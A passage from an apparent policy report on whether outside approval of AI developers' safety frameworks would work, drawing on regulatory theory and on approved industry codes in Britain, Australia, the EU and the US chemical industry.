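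The starting point matters too. Someone who begins at 20% would reach about 70% after a pass from the strict assessor, but only 37% after a pass from the lenient one. A second lenient pass would raise the original 70% to about 85%, but only if the two assessors' mistakes were unrelated. If both assessors read the same well-written file from the developer, it will probably mislead them both.

Outsiders rarely know how often an approval scheme passes applicants that should fail. A scheme that passes nearly everyone may be lenient, or its applicants may be good. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how governments can regulate business, describes one way to find out. A quality manager at a drug company suspected that his laboratory staff were recording weak batches as full strength, so he slipped under-strength samples into their work to see if the staff caught them.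 Someone overseeing AI assessors could likewise give them a file containing a known lapse.

### What a penalty changes

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would gain €100 million by skipping a safeguard, for instance by launching a month early without finishing its biological tests. If a regulator finds out and acts, the developer pays a fine of €600 million, or 3% of turnover, which is within the range that European law allows. One-sixth of €600 million is €100 million, so the developer profits on average from skipping the safeguard if the chance of a fine is below one in six.

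The chance of a fine is the chance that someone discovers the lapse multiplied by the chance that the regulator then acts. If outsiders discover one lapse in four and the regulator fines half of those, the chance is one in eight. The expected fine is then €75 million, which is less than the developer saves by skipping. An auditor with access to the test records might raise the discovery rate to one in two. The expected fine would then be €150 million, and skipping would no longer pay, even with no change in the law.

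Approval could also lower the chance of a fine. Discussing the White House accord of September 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked whether a positive audit would mean that the government won't take legal action. If it did, a developer that had passed a lenient audit could skip the safeguard with less risk of a fine than an unaudited one.

Stricter rules need stronger enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite report an argument by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser that a stricter rule costs more to follow, while the expected penalty for ignoring it stays about the same. Past some point, tightening the rule makes so many firms stop complying that overall performance falls. If our developer would save €200 million by skipping the safeguard, the chance of a €600 million fine would have to be at least one in three to deter it. A race between developers also increases the gain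 from skipping the safeguard, because it makes an early launch more valuable. If that gain is more than €600 million, even a certain fine won't deter the developer.

Now suppose the only penalty is the loss of a certificate. If the certificate brings in €30 million of profit from customers who insist on it, the developer would skip the safeguard even if it were certain to lose the certificate. If the chance of losing it were one in four, the certificate would have to be worth €400 million to deter the developer. It might be worth that much to a company that sells mainly to governments or banks. But most of the people a biological weapon would harm are not choosing between AI suppliers, so their safety has little effect on the certificate's commercial value.

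Governments could make the certificate a condition of selling the model, but Ayres and Braithwaite explain why this threat may not be believable. A regulator whose only sanction is withdrawing a licence will seldom use it, because it is too drastic for all but the most extraordinary offences. If withdrawal would cost the developer €10 billion but the regulator would do it in only one case in 200, the expected loss is €50 million, and the developer still saves money by skipping.

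### Which developers apply

Suppose there are ten developers, five careful and five careless, and approval is voluntary. Four careful developers and one careless one apply, and the assessor approves all five without checking them. Four of the five approved developers are careful, compared with one of the five unapproved ones. Comparing the two groups would make approval look very effective, although the assessor rejected nobody and no developer changed what it did.

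Developers that seek approval may already behave better than those that don't, and this selection problem undermines a lot of casual evidence for approval. To measure the effect of approval on conduct, a researcher has to compare developers' conduct before and after they applied, or compare them with similar developers that had no chance to apply. The better studies of certification in other industries try to do this. Selection may also partly explain why the first signatories of the 2023 White House commitments outscored the later ones.

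Outsiders can still learn something from which developers apply. In the example, someone who knew only that a developer had applied could reasonably raise their belief that it was careful from 50% to 80%. But this works only while careless developers stay away. If governments began to buy only from approved developers, all ten would apply and pass, and that belief would fall back to 50%. The applicants might even be worse than average if developers with poor reputations wanted the certificate most. A scheme with weak checks may therefore stop being informative once a lot depends on it.

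### The case for leaving frameworks to developers

Company insiders usually know much more than a visiting inspector. When Braithwaite studied the drug industry, he found an American firm that sent three of its own inspectors to its Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for over a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. An executive at an American company told him that its officers answered only what government inspectors asked, while the company's own inspectors could ask anyone anything. AI developers have a similar advantage, because their staff have worked with a model for months before any outsider sees it and know which tests gave odd results.

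Developers can also revise their own rules quickly. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that regulations written in 1992 would tend to freeze control methods at that year's state of the art. An approved biological test could go out of date much faster. A developer that finds a better test can adopt it the same week, unless it first needs an approver's consent.

With several frameworks in use, developers can try different tests and copy the one that works best. If they all have to use one approved test, they will all miss any danger it fails to detect. But Ayres and Braithwaite accept that some new methods will turn out worse than the old ones.

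Approval can also weaken a company's sense of responsibility. One senior drug executive told Braithwaite that if his company fudged some research results, it was the health department's job to find out. An AI developer could take the same attitude and stop looking for dangers once it had its certificate. People tend to take more care over rules they helped to write.

Smaller firms would find approval harder to afford. If it cost €10 million, that would be 0.05% of a €20 billion turnover but 5% of a €200 million one. The economist Sam Peltzman points out that even rules that improve safety on balance can have this effect (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Established drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller American banks disappeared after the Dodd-Frank financial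 reforms of 2010. The Cato Institute broadly welcomed the White House accord but objected that smaller developers had no say in rules that may eventually govern them.

These are good reasons to let developers draft the rules, but weaker reasons to let them alone judge whether the rules are adequate and whether developers have followed them. Ayres and Braithwaite used most of the same arguments to support rules that firms write and a regulator approves. They warned that companies more capable of regulating themselves "are not necessarily more willing to regulate effectively". They also suggested standard rules that a small firm could adopt without paying to write its own, which would remove some of the burden but not the cost of inspections.

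### How approval can turn into procedure

A strict assessor might become less strict over time. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described one way this can happen, using the example of American civil rights law. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarises her 1992 article, the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide for themselves what the word meant and how to measure their compliance. Many wrote policies and set up grievance procedures. Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) argues that these ideas of compliance spread among employers and then shaped how courts interpreted the law. A judge might then accept a grievance procedure as a sign of compliance, even if it did little for the people who used it.

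In a review of Edelman's book, Kimberly Krawiec picked out three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries. Frontier AI meets all three. The White House accord requires "robust" internal controls, and the Cato Institute asked which agency or document would determine what counts as robust. A year without a biological attack doesn't show that a developer's safeguards worked, because such attacks are rare anyway. Developers also have plenty of lawyers and consultants to tell them what an assessor will accept.

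Symbolic compliance raises the rate of wrongful passes. A careless developer might submit little documentation in the first year and fail. By the third year, it may have hired one of the assessor's former staff and copied the paperwork of a developer that passed. An assessor who relies on documents could go from passing 10% of careless developers to passing nearly all of them, even though the criteria haven't changed.

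More auditing won't necessarily help. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s and spread beyond finance to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power attributed this growth to political demands for accountability and control. A minister can meet such a demand by ordering an audit, whether or not the auditors find anything. Power also argued that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself. An auditor with no biologists on staff can confirm that a developer has a testing procedure and that the right executive signed the report, without knowing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

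A scheme's design can weaken or strengthen the tendency that Edelman and Power describe. A developer would find it much harder to satisfy an assessor with paperwork if the assessor ran the biological tests on the model itself, with the refusals switched off.

Regulatory capture can corrupt approval even when assessors are competent and look closely. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps rivals out. An industry would have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, so it prefers a barrier to entry. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that, in the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where the railways' average haul was longer and trucks therefore competed with them less. The pattern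 held after he accounted for farm trucks and road quality.

Large AI developers could help write approval criteria that they already meet and newcomers cannot afford. The criteria might be very demanding, so outsiders could think the scheme was tough when it actually served those developers. The approver might also become lenient towards the companies it deals with every week. Outsiders would then learn little from a pass about the largest developers, whose models probably matter most.

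Stigler claimed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A retrospective in the online publication ProMarket called this an overclaim and listed it first among five weaknesses in Stigler's article. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now closely associate it with the idea. Capture is a serious risk for AI approval, but it won't always favour the biggest companies. In Stigler's own example, when the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily consumption and the largest got 3.8%, which he attributed to the political strength of small firms.

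### Self-regulation with a threat behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite accepted much of the sceptics' case and asked what would make self-regulation work. They proposed a strategy that game theorists call tit-for-tat, in which the regulator starts by cooperating, punishes a firm that cheats, and cooperates again if the firm reforms. The regulator also needs a range of penalties, which they drew as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the bottom, where the regulator uses persuasion. If a firm keeps resisting, the regulator moves up through warning letters, fines and prosecution to suspending and finally revoking its licence. Braithwaite explains on his website that firms are motivated to cooperate at the base when the regulator signals that it can escalate. A regulator with these options can punish a skipped test with something less than a ban, so its threats are easier to believe.

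They had reasons to keep punishment in the background. Executives told Braithwaite that they cared about obeying the law and behaving responsibly as well as about profit, and he saw some of them take costly steps that no regulator was likely to force on them. Inspectors who assume the worst offend such people and learn less from them. In coal mines and nursing homes, staff often took a friendly inspector aside and pointed out problems. The calculations about the €600 million fine leave out both these motives and this cooperation, so they probably understate how often a diligent developer would comply and how much a hostile regulator could lose.

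Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience with American price controls in the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20% of firms would comply with any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These are one official's impressions, and they may not fit a handful of AI developers. But if they were right and the threat was credible, an outsider could be up to 95% confident that a firm would comply before any assessor had looked at it. Without the threat, confidence might start at 20%, and a pass from the strict assessor would raise it only to about 70%.

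Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation" for industries where firms know far more than the state. Each firm writes its own rules, and a regulator approves them or sends them back. The firm's own compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and the regulator checks that these staff are independent and tough enough. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. If managers overrule the compliance director, the director has to tell the regulator or face prosecution. Under such a duty, OpenAI's leadership could still overrule its safety advisers, but it could no longer keep the disagreement from the regulator.

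American coal mining already had parts of this model. Companies wrote their own roof-support plans, and the government approved them. When an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company failed to follow an approved plan and a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced him to 60 days in prison. Approval could also be quick. Mine safety officials said most plans took a couple of person-days of work, although an innovative dust-control plan could take up to 30. An AI framework would surely take longer, but the approver wouldn't have to write it from scratch.

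The proposal meets only some of the sceptics' objections. A compliance office that a company set up for show becomes harder to ignore once its director risks prosecution for staying silent. To limit capture, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to take part in the process, though they hoped these groups would be credible watchdogs rather than equal partners. To the objection that company lawyers would draft rules with loopholes, they replied only that lawyers exploit loopholes in government rules too, which is not a satisfactory answer.

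The evidence for the pyramid is also thinner than its popularity suggests. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had studied 96 Australian regulators and found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The threat may have been enough to make firms comply, or the regulators may have been timid. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show which agencies were more effective. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejected the idea that a big threat at the top always helps, citing research that nonviolent resistance to regimes succeeds twice as often as armed struggle. Fining a company is so different from armed struggle that that research barely weakens the narrower claim about business regulation.

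A larger difficulty for AI is that tit-for-tat depends on the regulator and the firm dealing with each other repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails in a one-off encounter with a firm that cares only about profit. A regulator can forgive a late report and watch for improvement, but if a firm releases model weights that help a novice make a biological weapon, nobody can recall the copies. To prevent such a release, the regulator would have to punish the firm before launch for skipping a test or silencing its compliance director, even if the model later turned out to be harmless.

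## What happened when regulators approved industry codes in other fields?

Regulators in Britain, Australia and the European Union have for years approved codes that industries write for themselves, in businesses ranging from carpet shops to cloud computing. In the four schemes compared here, a trade association usually writes one code for many firms, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite wanted each firm to write its own. All four approvers could reject a bad draft, but only Australia's online safety regulator could then write a binding rule itself. Its scheme also covers the most firms.

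| Scheme | Who drafts | Approver's test | Firms covered | If the approver refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British consumer codes | Trade associations and similar bodies | Published criteria, then evidence that the code works | Members of bodies that apply | Firms trade without the logo |
| Australian online safety | Industry associations | Appropriate community safeguards | A whole section of the industry | The regulator can write a binding standard |
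| Australian banking | The banks' association | The regulator's published criteria | Banks that subscribe | The banks go without approval |
| European data protection | Associations | Compliance with the law and sufficient safeguards | Firms that sign up | The law applies anyway |

### British consumer codes

Britain began with a weak form of endorsement. From 1973 the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the government's consumer regulator, had a duty to encourage trade associations to write codes of practice. By 2000, according to the National Audit Office's *The Office of Fair Trading* (2003), the OFT believed that the codes often set low standards, that compliance was patchy and that customers had no means of redress. It withdrew its support from every existing code at the end of 2001 and started again.

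The new scheme had two stages. In the first, the OFT compared a code's text with its criteria. The Department for Business, Innovation & Skills' *Consumer Landscape Review* (2011) lists criteria that include fair contracts, protection for prepayments, monitoring of members and an independent route for complaints. In the second stage, the association had to show that the code was working, using evidence such as complaints data and independent customer surveys. Its members could display the OFT's logo only after the code passed this stage. An AI approver that copied this design would first accept the written plan for a developer's biological test, but withhold approval until the developer showed that it had run the test properly on real models.

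The OFT's scrutiny changed the codes. By October 2002 eight organisations had each submitted a draft, and the OFT thought none was good enough. One of them, the Direct Selling Association, revised its code to define direct selling more clearly, recognise the contractual relationship between customers and sellers' agents, and comply fully with the regulations on direct selling. The OFT counted all three changes as improvements, although the last only brought the code into line with existing law.

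The first three codes took more than a year on average to pass the first stage of approval, partly because the associations had to consult their members and sometimes amend their constitutions. The National Audit Office reported that the second stage would take at least another nine months. Consumer groups were supposed to comment on how well each code worked, but worried that they didn't have the staff to do it.

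Take-up was low too. In 2004 a minister told the UK Parliament (*Consumer Codes*) that six codes had passed the first stage and that another 40 organisations had approached the OFT. By 2011 only ten codes had full approval. Removal firms, will-writers and carpet sellers had approved codes, but travel agents and funeral directors did not, although the OFT had made both trades a priority ten years earlier. Associations withdrew some applications, and the OFT closed others.

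The Department for Business, Innovation & Skills blamed the cost, the long wait and the scheme's obscurity. A 2006 evaluation put the cost at £142 to £184 per business, excluding staff time, which is not much for a firm that expects the logo to bring in customers. But even after a publicity campaign in 2008, fewer than 20% of consumers recognised the logo, so firms had little reason to accept stricter rules to use it.

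The OFT also commissioned two independent evaluations of the scheme, which makes it the best measured of the four. The 2006 evaluation found that members of approved codes had better organised customer service than other firms, and several associations said they had strengthened their codes to win approval. Members reported a fall in complaints of 1.2 percentage points compared with non-members. More than half thought the benefits outweighed the costs, and 3% thought the reverse. The evaluators warned that better firms might have been more likely to belong to an approved code.

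The 2010 evaluation asked customers in three trades how satisfied they were.

| Trade | Status of the code | "Very satisfied" customers of members or applicants | "Very satisfied" customers of other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpets | Approved | 64% | 47% |
| Assistive products, such as mobility aids | Passed the first stage | 68% | 60% |
| Car servicing and repair | Passed the first stage during the study | 37% | 54% |

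Garages that applied for approval scored 17 points lower on customer satisfaction, but approval can't have caused this, because their code had barely passed the first stage. They were probably worse to begin with, or had more difficult customers. Selection could also have produced the 17-point gap in favour of the carpet sellers, so that result doesn't show that approval worked.

In 2011 the government proposed to stop funding the scheme, which would save £0.8 million a year. It cited the delays, low awareness and the existence of other schemes. The department did not estimate what consumers might lose, so its estimated net benefit of £5.1 million over ten years reflects only the savings. It acknowledged that another approver might approve codes more readily than the OFT.

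The scheme passed to the Chartered Trading Standards Institute, a professional body, in April 2013. The institute's *About the Approved Code Scheme* explains that a separate board of up to seven people decides which codes to approve, while the institute's staff audit them. A panel of code sponsors evaluates the board's decisions and advises on changes to the criteria. Sponsors therefore have a say in the standards they are assessed against, although the board makes the final decision.

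The Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *CTSI Code Annual Report 2020* counted almost 80,000 member businesses. *The Approved Code Scheme Annual Report 2024* (2025), also from the institute, counted more than 40,000 and listed this under "expansion". One or two large associations leaving could explain the fall, but the fall still shows how quickly coverage can shrink when firms are free to leave. In 2024 the scheme covered £55 billion of consumer spending, and customers recovered over £2 million through dispute resolution, or about 4p for every £1,000 spent. The figure could be so low because members treat customers well or because few customers with a complaint reach dispute resolution.

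*Consumer protection in the green heating and insulation sector* (2023) gives some evidence of how such codes work in practice. In this review, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which took over much of the OFT's work, examined several bodies that set standards for installers of heat pumps, solar panels and insulation, including two bodies with approved consumer codes. It found that the bodies varied widely in how often and how thoroughly they inspected their members, that some checked the technical work more than the treatment of customers, and that the complaints process was confusing. These findings cover the whole group, so the two with approved codes may have done better than the rest.

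The CMA had no strong concerns about the small sample of contracts it reviewed, which included model terms that the two approved codes supply to their members. Approval may therefore have improved the contract wording more than the inspections, although the sample is too small to be sure. A year later, the CMA concluded in its *Consumer protection review update on the standards landscape* that standards bodies could not solve all the problems alone. It asked the government to consider making dispute resolution compulsory across the sector, because an installer outside these schemes can otherwise refuse to take part.

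Part 1 of the Enterprise Act 2002 let the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) approve a code, or withdraw approval, under published criteria. A garage that the OFT turned down, or that never applied, still had to obey consumer law but could ignore the code. Most of Britain's national newspapers have likewise stayed outside its system of officially recognised press regulators.

### Online safety in Australia

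Australia gave its regulator much more power. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for eight sections of the online industry, including social media, search engines and app stores. The eSafety Commissioner, who heads the online safety regulator, registers a code if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". Registration makes the code mandatory for that whole section of the industry. According to a press release distributed by Medianet (2023), the regulator can investigate breaches, seek injunctions and pursue fines of almost A$700,000 a day while a breach continues.

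The first codes dealt with the worst illegal material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content. In mid-2023 the Commissioner accepted five of the eight drafts, which took effect on 16 December. She refused two:

- The code for "designated internet services" covered apps, websites and file storage such as Apple's iCloud.
- The code for "relevant electronic services" covered messaging, dating and online games.

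In its formal decision on the first of these, eSafety (2023) said that the draft failed to provide appropriate safeguards on matters of substantial relevance to the community. eSafety also announced that it would write its own standard and consult the public on it. The Communications Alliance (2023), an industry body that had helped draft the codes, welcomed the five registrations as recognition of the codes' "substantial safeguards".

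The Commissioner put off her decision on the draft code for search engines because companies were adding generative AI to search faster than the drafters had allowed for. According to Medianet (2023), the industry redrafted the code and she registered it in September, about three months later. In this case, the regulator noticed that a draft was out of date and got it changed before approving it. Sceptics worry that approval will lock in outdated rules, and a harder test of that worry is whether a regulator reopens a code it has already accepted.

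The two replacement standards took much longer. eSafety registered them on 21 June 2024, nearly 13 months after refusing the drafts, and they took effect on 22 December, according to its *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*. Messaging and file storage services therefore came under binding rules a year after social media.

A second round of codes, meant to keep pornography and other adult material away from children, went more smoothly. In June 2025 the Commissioner accepted three codes that the industry had redrafted the month before. Everingham, in *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes*, reported that she wanted further commitments before registering the rest, which covered app stores, devices, social media and AI systems. By September, according to Medianet (2025), she had registered six more, whose scope included AI companion chatbots.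 She didn't have to replace any of them with a standard. The industry may have taken that threat more seriously because it had already seen her refuse two codes and write her own rules.

Medianet noted that companies were already taking some of the measures in the new codes. For those companies, registration changed little except to make the measures harder to drop. Registration matters more for companies that had done nothing, because they cannot avoid a mandatory code by declining to sign it. The British scheme could not reach such companies.

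These dates don't show whether children now see less harmful material. The daily fine also suits long-running breaches better than sudden ones. A platform that left a banned feature running for a year could face about A$250 million, a serious threat even to a large company. A developer that released dangerous model weights, however, would do most of the damage on the first day, before the fines had added up.

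### Australia's banking code

The Australian Banking Association writes the code that sets out how its member banks treat individuals and small businesses. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, can approve the code. In its current guide for applicants, ASIC (2025) describes a code as "essentially a set of enforceable rules" for the firms that subscribe, and explains how it assesses, reviews and revokes approval.

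The banks' association submitted a draft code to ASIC in December 2017. ASIC requested amendments several times and did not approve the code until July 2018, according to Investor Daily's *ASIC approves ABA code of practice* (2018). The code protected small businesses that borrowed up to A$3 million, a definition that covered between 92% and 97% of Australian businesses by the estimate in Money Management's *ASIC approves ABA Code of Practice*. ASIC made its approval conditional on an independent review of the small business definition within 18 months.

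While ASIC was considering the draft, a royal commission led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne was hearing evidence of misconduct in the financial industry. In its final report, in February 2019, the commission found that financial firms had charged customers for services they never provided, and it criticised ASIC for negotiating with offenders instead of taking them to court. The scandal shows that a regulator with legal powers may be reluctant to use them. It doesn't show that an approved code had failed, because the approved code didn't take effect until that July.

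Hayne recommended that some code provisions be enforceable by law, and Parliament passed legislation to allow this in 2020. Breaching such a provision is against the law, and ASIC can seek civil penalties. However, Insurance Business' *ASIC updates code guidance for financial services and credit* explains that the industry, as the code's owner, chooses which provisions to nominate, and ASIC then assesses them as part of the whole code. An AI developer in that position might nominate its promise to publish an annual report and leave out its promise to withhold a dangerous model.

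According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *ASIC approves ABA's revised Banking Code*, ASIC considered using the power on the banks' commitment to treat customers in a "fair, reasonable and ethical" manner when it reviewed the latest version of the code. A court would find such a promise hard to apply, much like the AI companies' promises of "robust" controls. When ASIC approved the new version in June 2024, BNN Bloomberg (2024) still described it as "not a legally enforceable document".

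That description goes a little too far. Bright Law's *Banking Code 2025 updates approved* points out that the code's obligations are contractual promises from the bank to its customers and their guarantors. A customer can bring a claim if the bank breaks one, even if ASIC cannot fine the bank for it. An independent committee also monitors the banks' compliance. A contract works reasonably well in banking because the person a bank harms is usually its customer. It would do little for the victims of a biological weapon, who may never have dealt with the AI developer.

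ASIC's clearest achievement was to keep the banks from weakening the code. ASIC reported in *ASIC approves enhanced Banking Code of Practice* that the association had agreed to fix "critical gaps" and retain key protections. According to Banking Day's *Revised banking code gets green light*, ASIC wanted to keep, among other protections, the duty to act with the care and skill of a "diligent and prudent banker" towards borrowers and guarantors. The new version also raised the borrowing limit for small businesses to A$5 million, so the code covered about 10,000 more of them. The banks dropped some provisions, but only because legislation now covered the same matters.

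Anthropic did not need outside approval to remove the promise to pause from its own safety framework. If a regulator like ASIC had approved the framework, Anthropic would have had to defend the change to that regulator or give up the approval, as banks can. The government can impose a mandatory code on the financial industry by regulation, but ASIC cannot impose one by refusing a draft.

### European data protection

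The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, sets broad duties for anyone who handles personal data. Associations can draft codes that explain how those duties apply in a particular field, such as cloud computing or clinical research. The national data protection authority reviews the draft and approves it if it complies with the GDPR and provides "sufficient appropriate safeguards", according to datenschutz notizen's *EDPB publishes opinion on the code of conduct for service providers*. A code that covers several countries also goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities.

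The GDPR is more thorough about monitoring than the other three schemes. Article 41 (*CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*) lets a separate body monitor whether firms follow an approved code. To be accredited by the data protection authority, the body must show that it is independent, knows the subject and can handle complaints. If a firm breaks the code, the body can suspend or expel the firm from the code and must tell the authority. The authority can withdraw accreditation if the body does its job badly. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the inspectors work outside the firm.

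Few industry codes have been approved under the GDPR. When the European Commission reviewed the law in 2024, six years after it took effect, there were two transnational codes and six national ones, according to the EU Cloud CoC's *Echoes of Synergy*. The EDPB's *Codes of conduct* register had 39 entries in June 2026, but some of those are requirements for accrediting monitoring bodies rather than codes.

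The EU Cloud CoC article attributes the small number of codes to unclear procedures and too little encouragement from the authorities, and reports that the Commission broadly agreed. The article comes from SCOPE Europe, which monitors such codes and would gain from having more of them, so the organisation has a reason to blame the procedure. *5th Anniversary GDPR Developing Codes of Conduct and Monitoring at scale* (2023), from SRIW, a German self-regulation body with a similar interest, suggests that codes should share standard parts so that the authorities would already know much of each new draft and could concentrate on what was specific to it.

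Faster approval would help, but firms also have little to gain from joining a code. A company that follows an approved code can use it as one element in showing that it complies with the GDPR, but must submit to monitoring in return. Companies that don't join have the same legal duties without the extra monitoring, so many will prefer to hire a lawyer and interpret the law themselves. The European code of practice for AI models likewise supplements legal duties that apply to companies whether or not they sign it.

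Low take-up matters less here than it did in Britain, because the GDPR still binds companies that stay out. But the public loses useful detail. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and a good code could specify what that means for a hospital or a cloud provider. Without one, companies and authorities have to decide case by case.

### The power to refuse and replace

Whether an applicant accepts a stricter draft depends on what happens if it refuses. Suppose, with invented figures, that an approver wants a biological test that would cost a developer €20 million a year, and that the approver's logo is worth €5 million a year in extra business. A developer that cares only about profit would refuse the test and do without the logo. But if refusal let the approver impose its own standard, that standard might cost the developer €30 million a year, because the approver knows less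 about how the developer works. The developer would then accept the €20 million test, even if the logo were worth nothing.

Britain's OFT was in a weaker position than the Australian Commissioner, and it had ten codes after ten years. The Commissioner got a new search code in about three months, and further commitments from several other sections of the industry in 2025. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the OFT dealt with associations of small traders and the Commissioner with some of the richest companies in the world. The British associations also had to collect evidence that their codes worked, which the Australian ones did not. Even so, a technology company would probably have had little reason to concede much to a regulator that could only withhold a logo.

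The Australian design has a flaw, though, because a company can gain by submitting a poor draft that takes time to replace. In the example, a developer that accepts the test pays €20 million a year from the start. If it submits a poor draft and the approver takes a year to write a standard, it pays nothing in the first year and €30 million a year after that. Either way, it has paid €60 million by the end of the third year, but until then stalling leaves it better off. Three years is a long time in AI, and a developer might reasonably expect the rules to have changed again by then. Nothing suggests that the Australian companies stalled on purpose, but the two sections with the worst drafts did get an extra year without binding rules.

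The delay puts pressure on the regulator too. A regulator that worries about harm in the meantime may well accept a mediocre code now rather than wait a year and a half for a better standard. Publishing a default standard before anyone submits a draft code, to take effect as soon as the regulator rejects the draft, would avoid this problem, but Australian law does not allow it. According to a statement by eSafety, the Commissioner can make a standard only after she has found a code inadequate. Parliament can then strike down the standard, but it cannot strike down a code that the industry drafted. Companies that dislike a standard therefore get another chance to defeat it, which gives the regulator one more reason to settle for a code.

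The regulator must also be able to write a replacement rule. eSafety needed nearly 13 months to replace two codes, even though it knew the field well and could start from the industry's drafts. A regulator with no biologists could refuse a developer's biological test but would struggle to produce a better one. If the developer knew that, the legal power to replace its test would give the regulator little more leverage than the OFT had over a garage.

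## Does certification change what firms do?

The American chemical industry has come closest to running an experiment on adding an outside check to a voluntary code. For about fifteen years, its trade association took members' word that they were following its safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care. It then required every member to get certified by an outside auditor. Researchers compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change and found no clear improvement in pollution or accidents. Other certification schemes have had better results, and at least one has had worse.

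### Responsible Care without outside checks

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and the public blamed the whole industry. Companies had to follow the programme to remain members. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. AI developers' safety frameworks have much the same structure.

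King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. American plants have to report their toxic emissions to a public register, so the researchers didn't have to rely on what companies said about the programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their sector. After joining, they also improved more slowly than the others, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where annual improvement had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The gap was small and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. But that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect.

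Their before-and-after comparison is more informative. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside pressure towards companies that hadn't joined. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so many members could truthfully have advertised large reductions that had nothing to do with Responsible Care.

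A company that finds pollution hard to cut may join a voluntary programme to get help, which makes the programme look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this selection in a sample of 3,278 plants, using the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. In their example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme even though nothing had changed in Louisiana. Plants like the one in Louisiana give a fairer idea of what membership does.

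An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several calculations, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, which would cancel about a year of the average plant's progress.

In the raw averages, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% for non-members. The unfavourable finding therefore depends on the adjustments, including an assumption that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another. If Dow's engineers did take a new technique from New Jersey to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting reduction in pollution to Responsible Care. That error would make the programme look better, so it can't explain the finding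 of no benefit.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members had significantly fewer accidents than comparable non-members. An explosion injures a company's own staff and wrecks its own equipment, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A company may need little supervision to follow a code that protects it from losses. An AI developer has a similar interest in stopping its agents from damaging customers' systems, but much less interest in preventing a novice from misusing a model that works well for everyone else.

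### What certification added to Responsible Care

The association first tried peer review. From 1996, people from other chemical companies could visit a member and look at its management systems, but they did not audit its emissions or its compliance with the law. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe a test of Responsible Care's openness by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation. In 1992 the group phoned 192 facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the test in 1998, two years after peer review began, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

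In 2002 the association decided to require certification, with accredited outside auditors visiting each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Companies would have to renew their certificates every three years. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round. King had reason to expect an improvement. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and cited a federal report that said his research with Lenox had directly helped Responsible Care.

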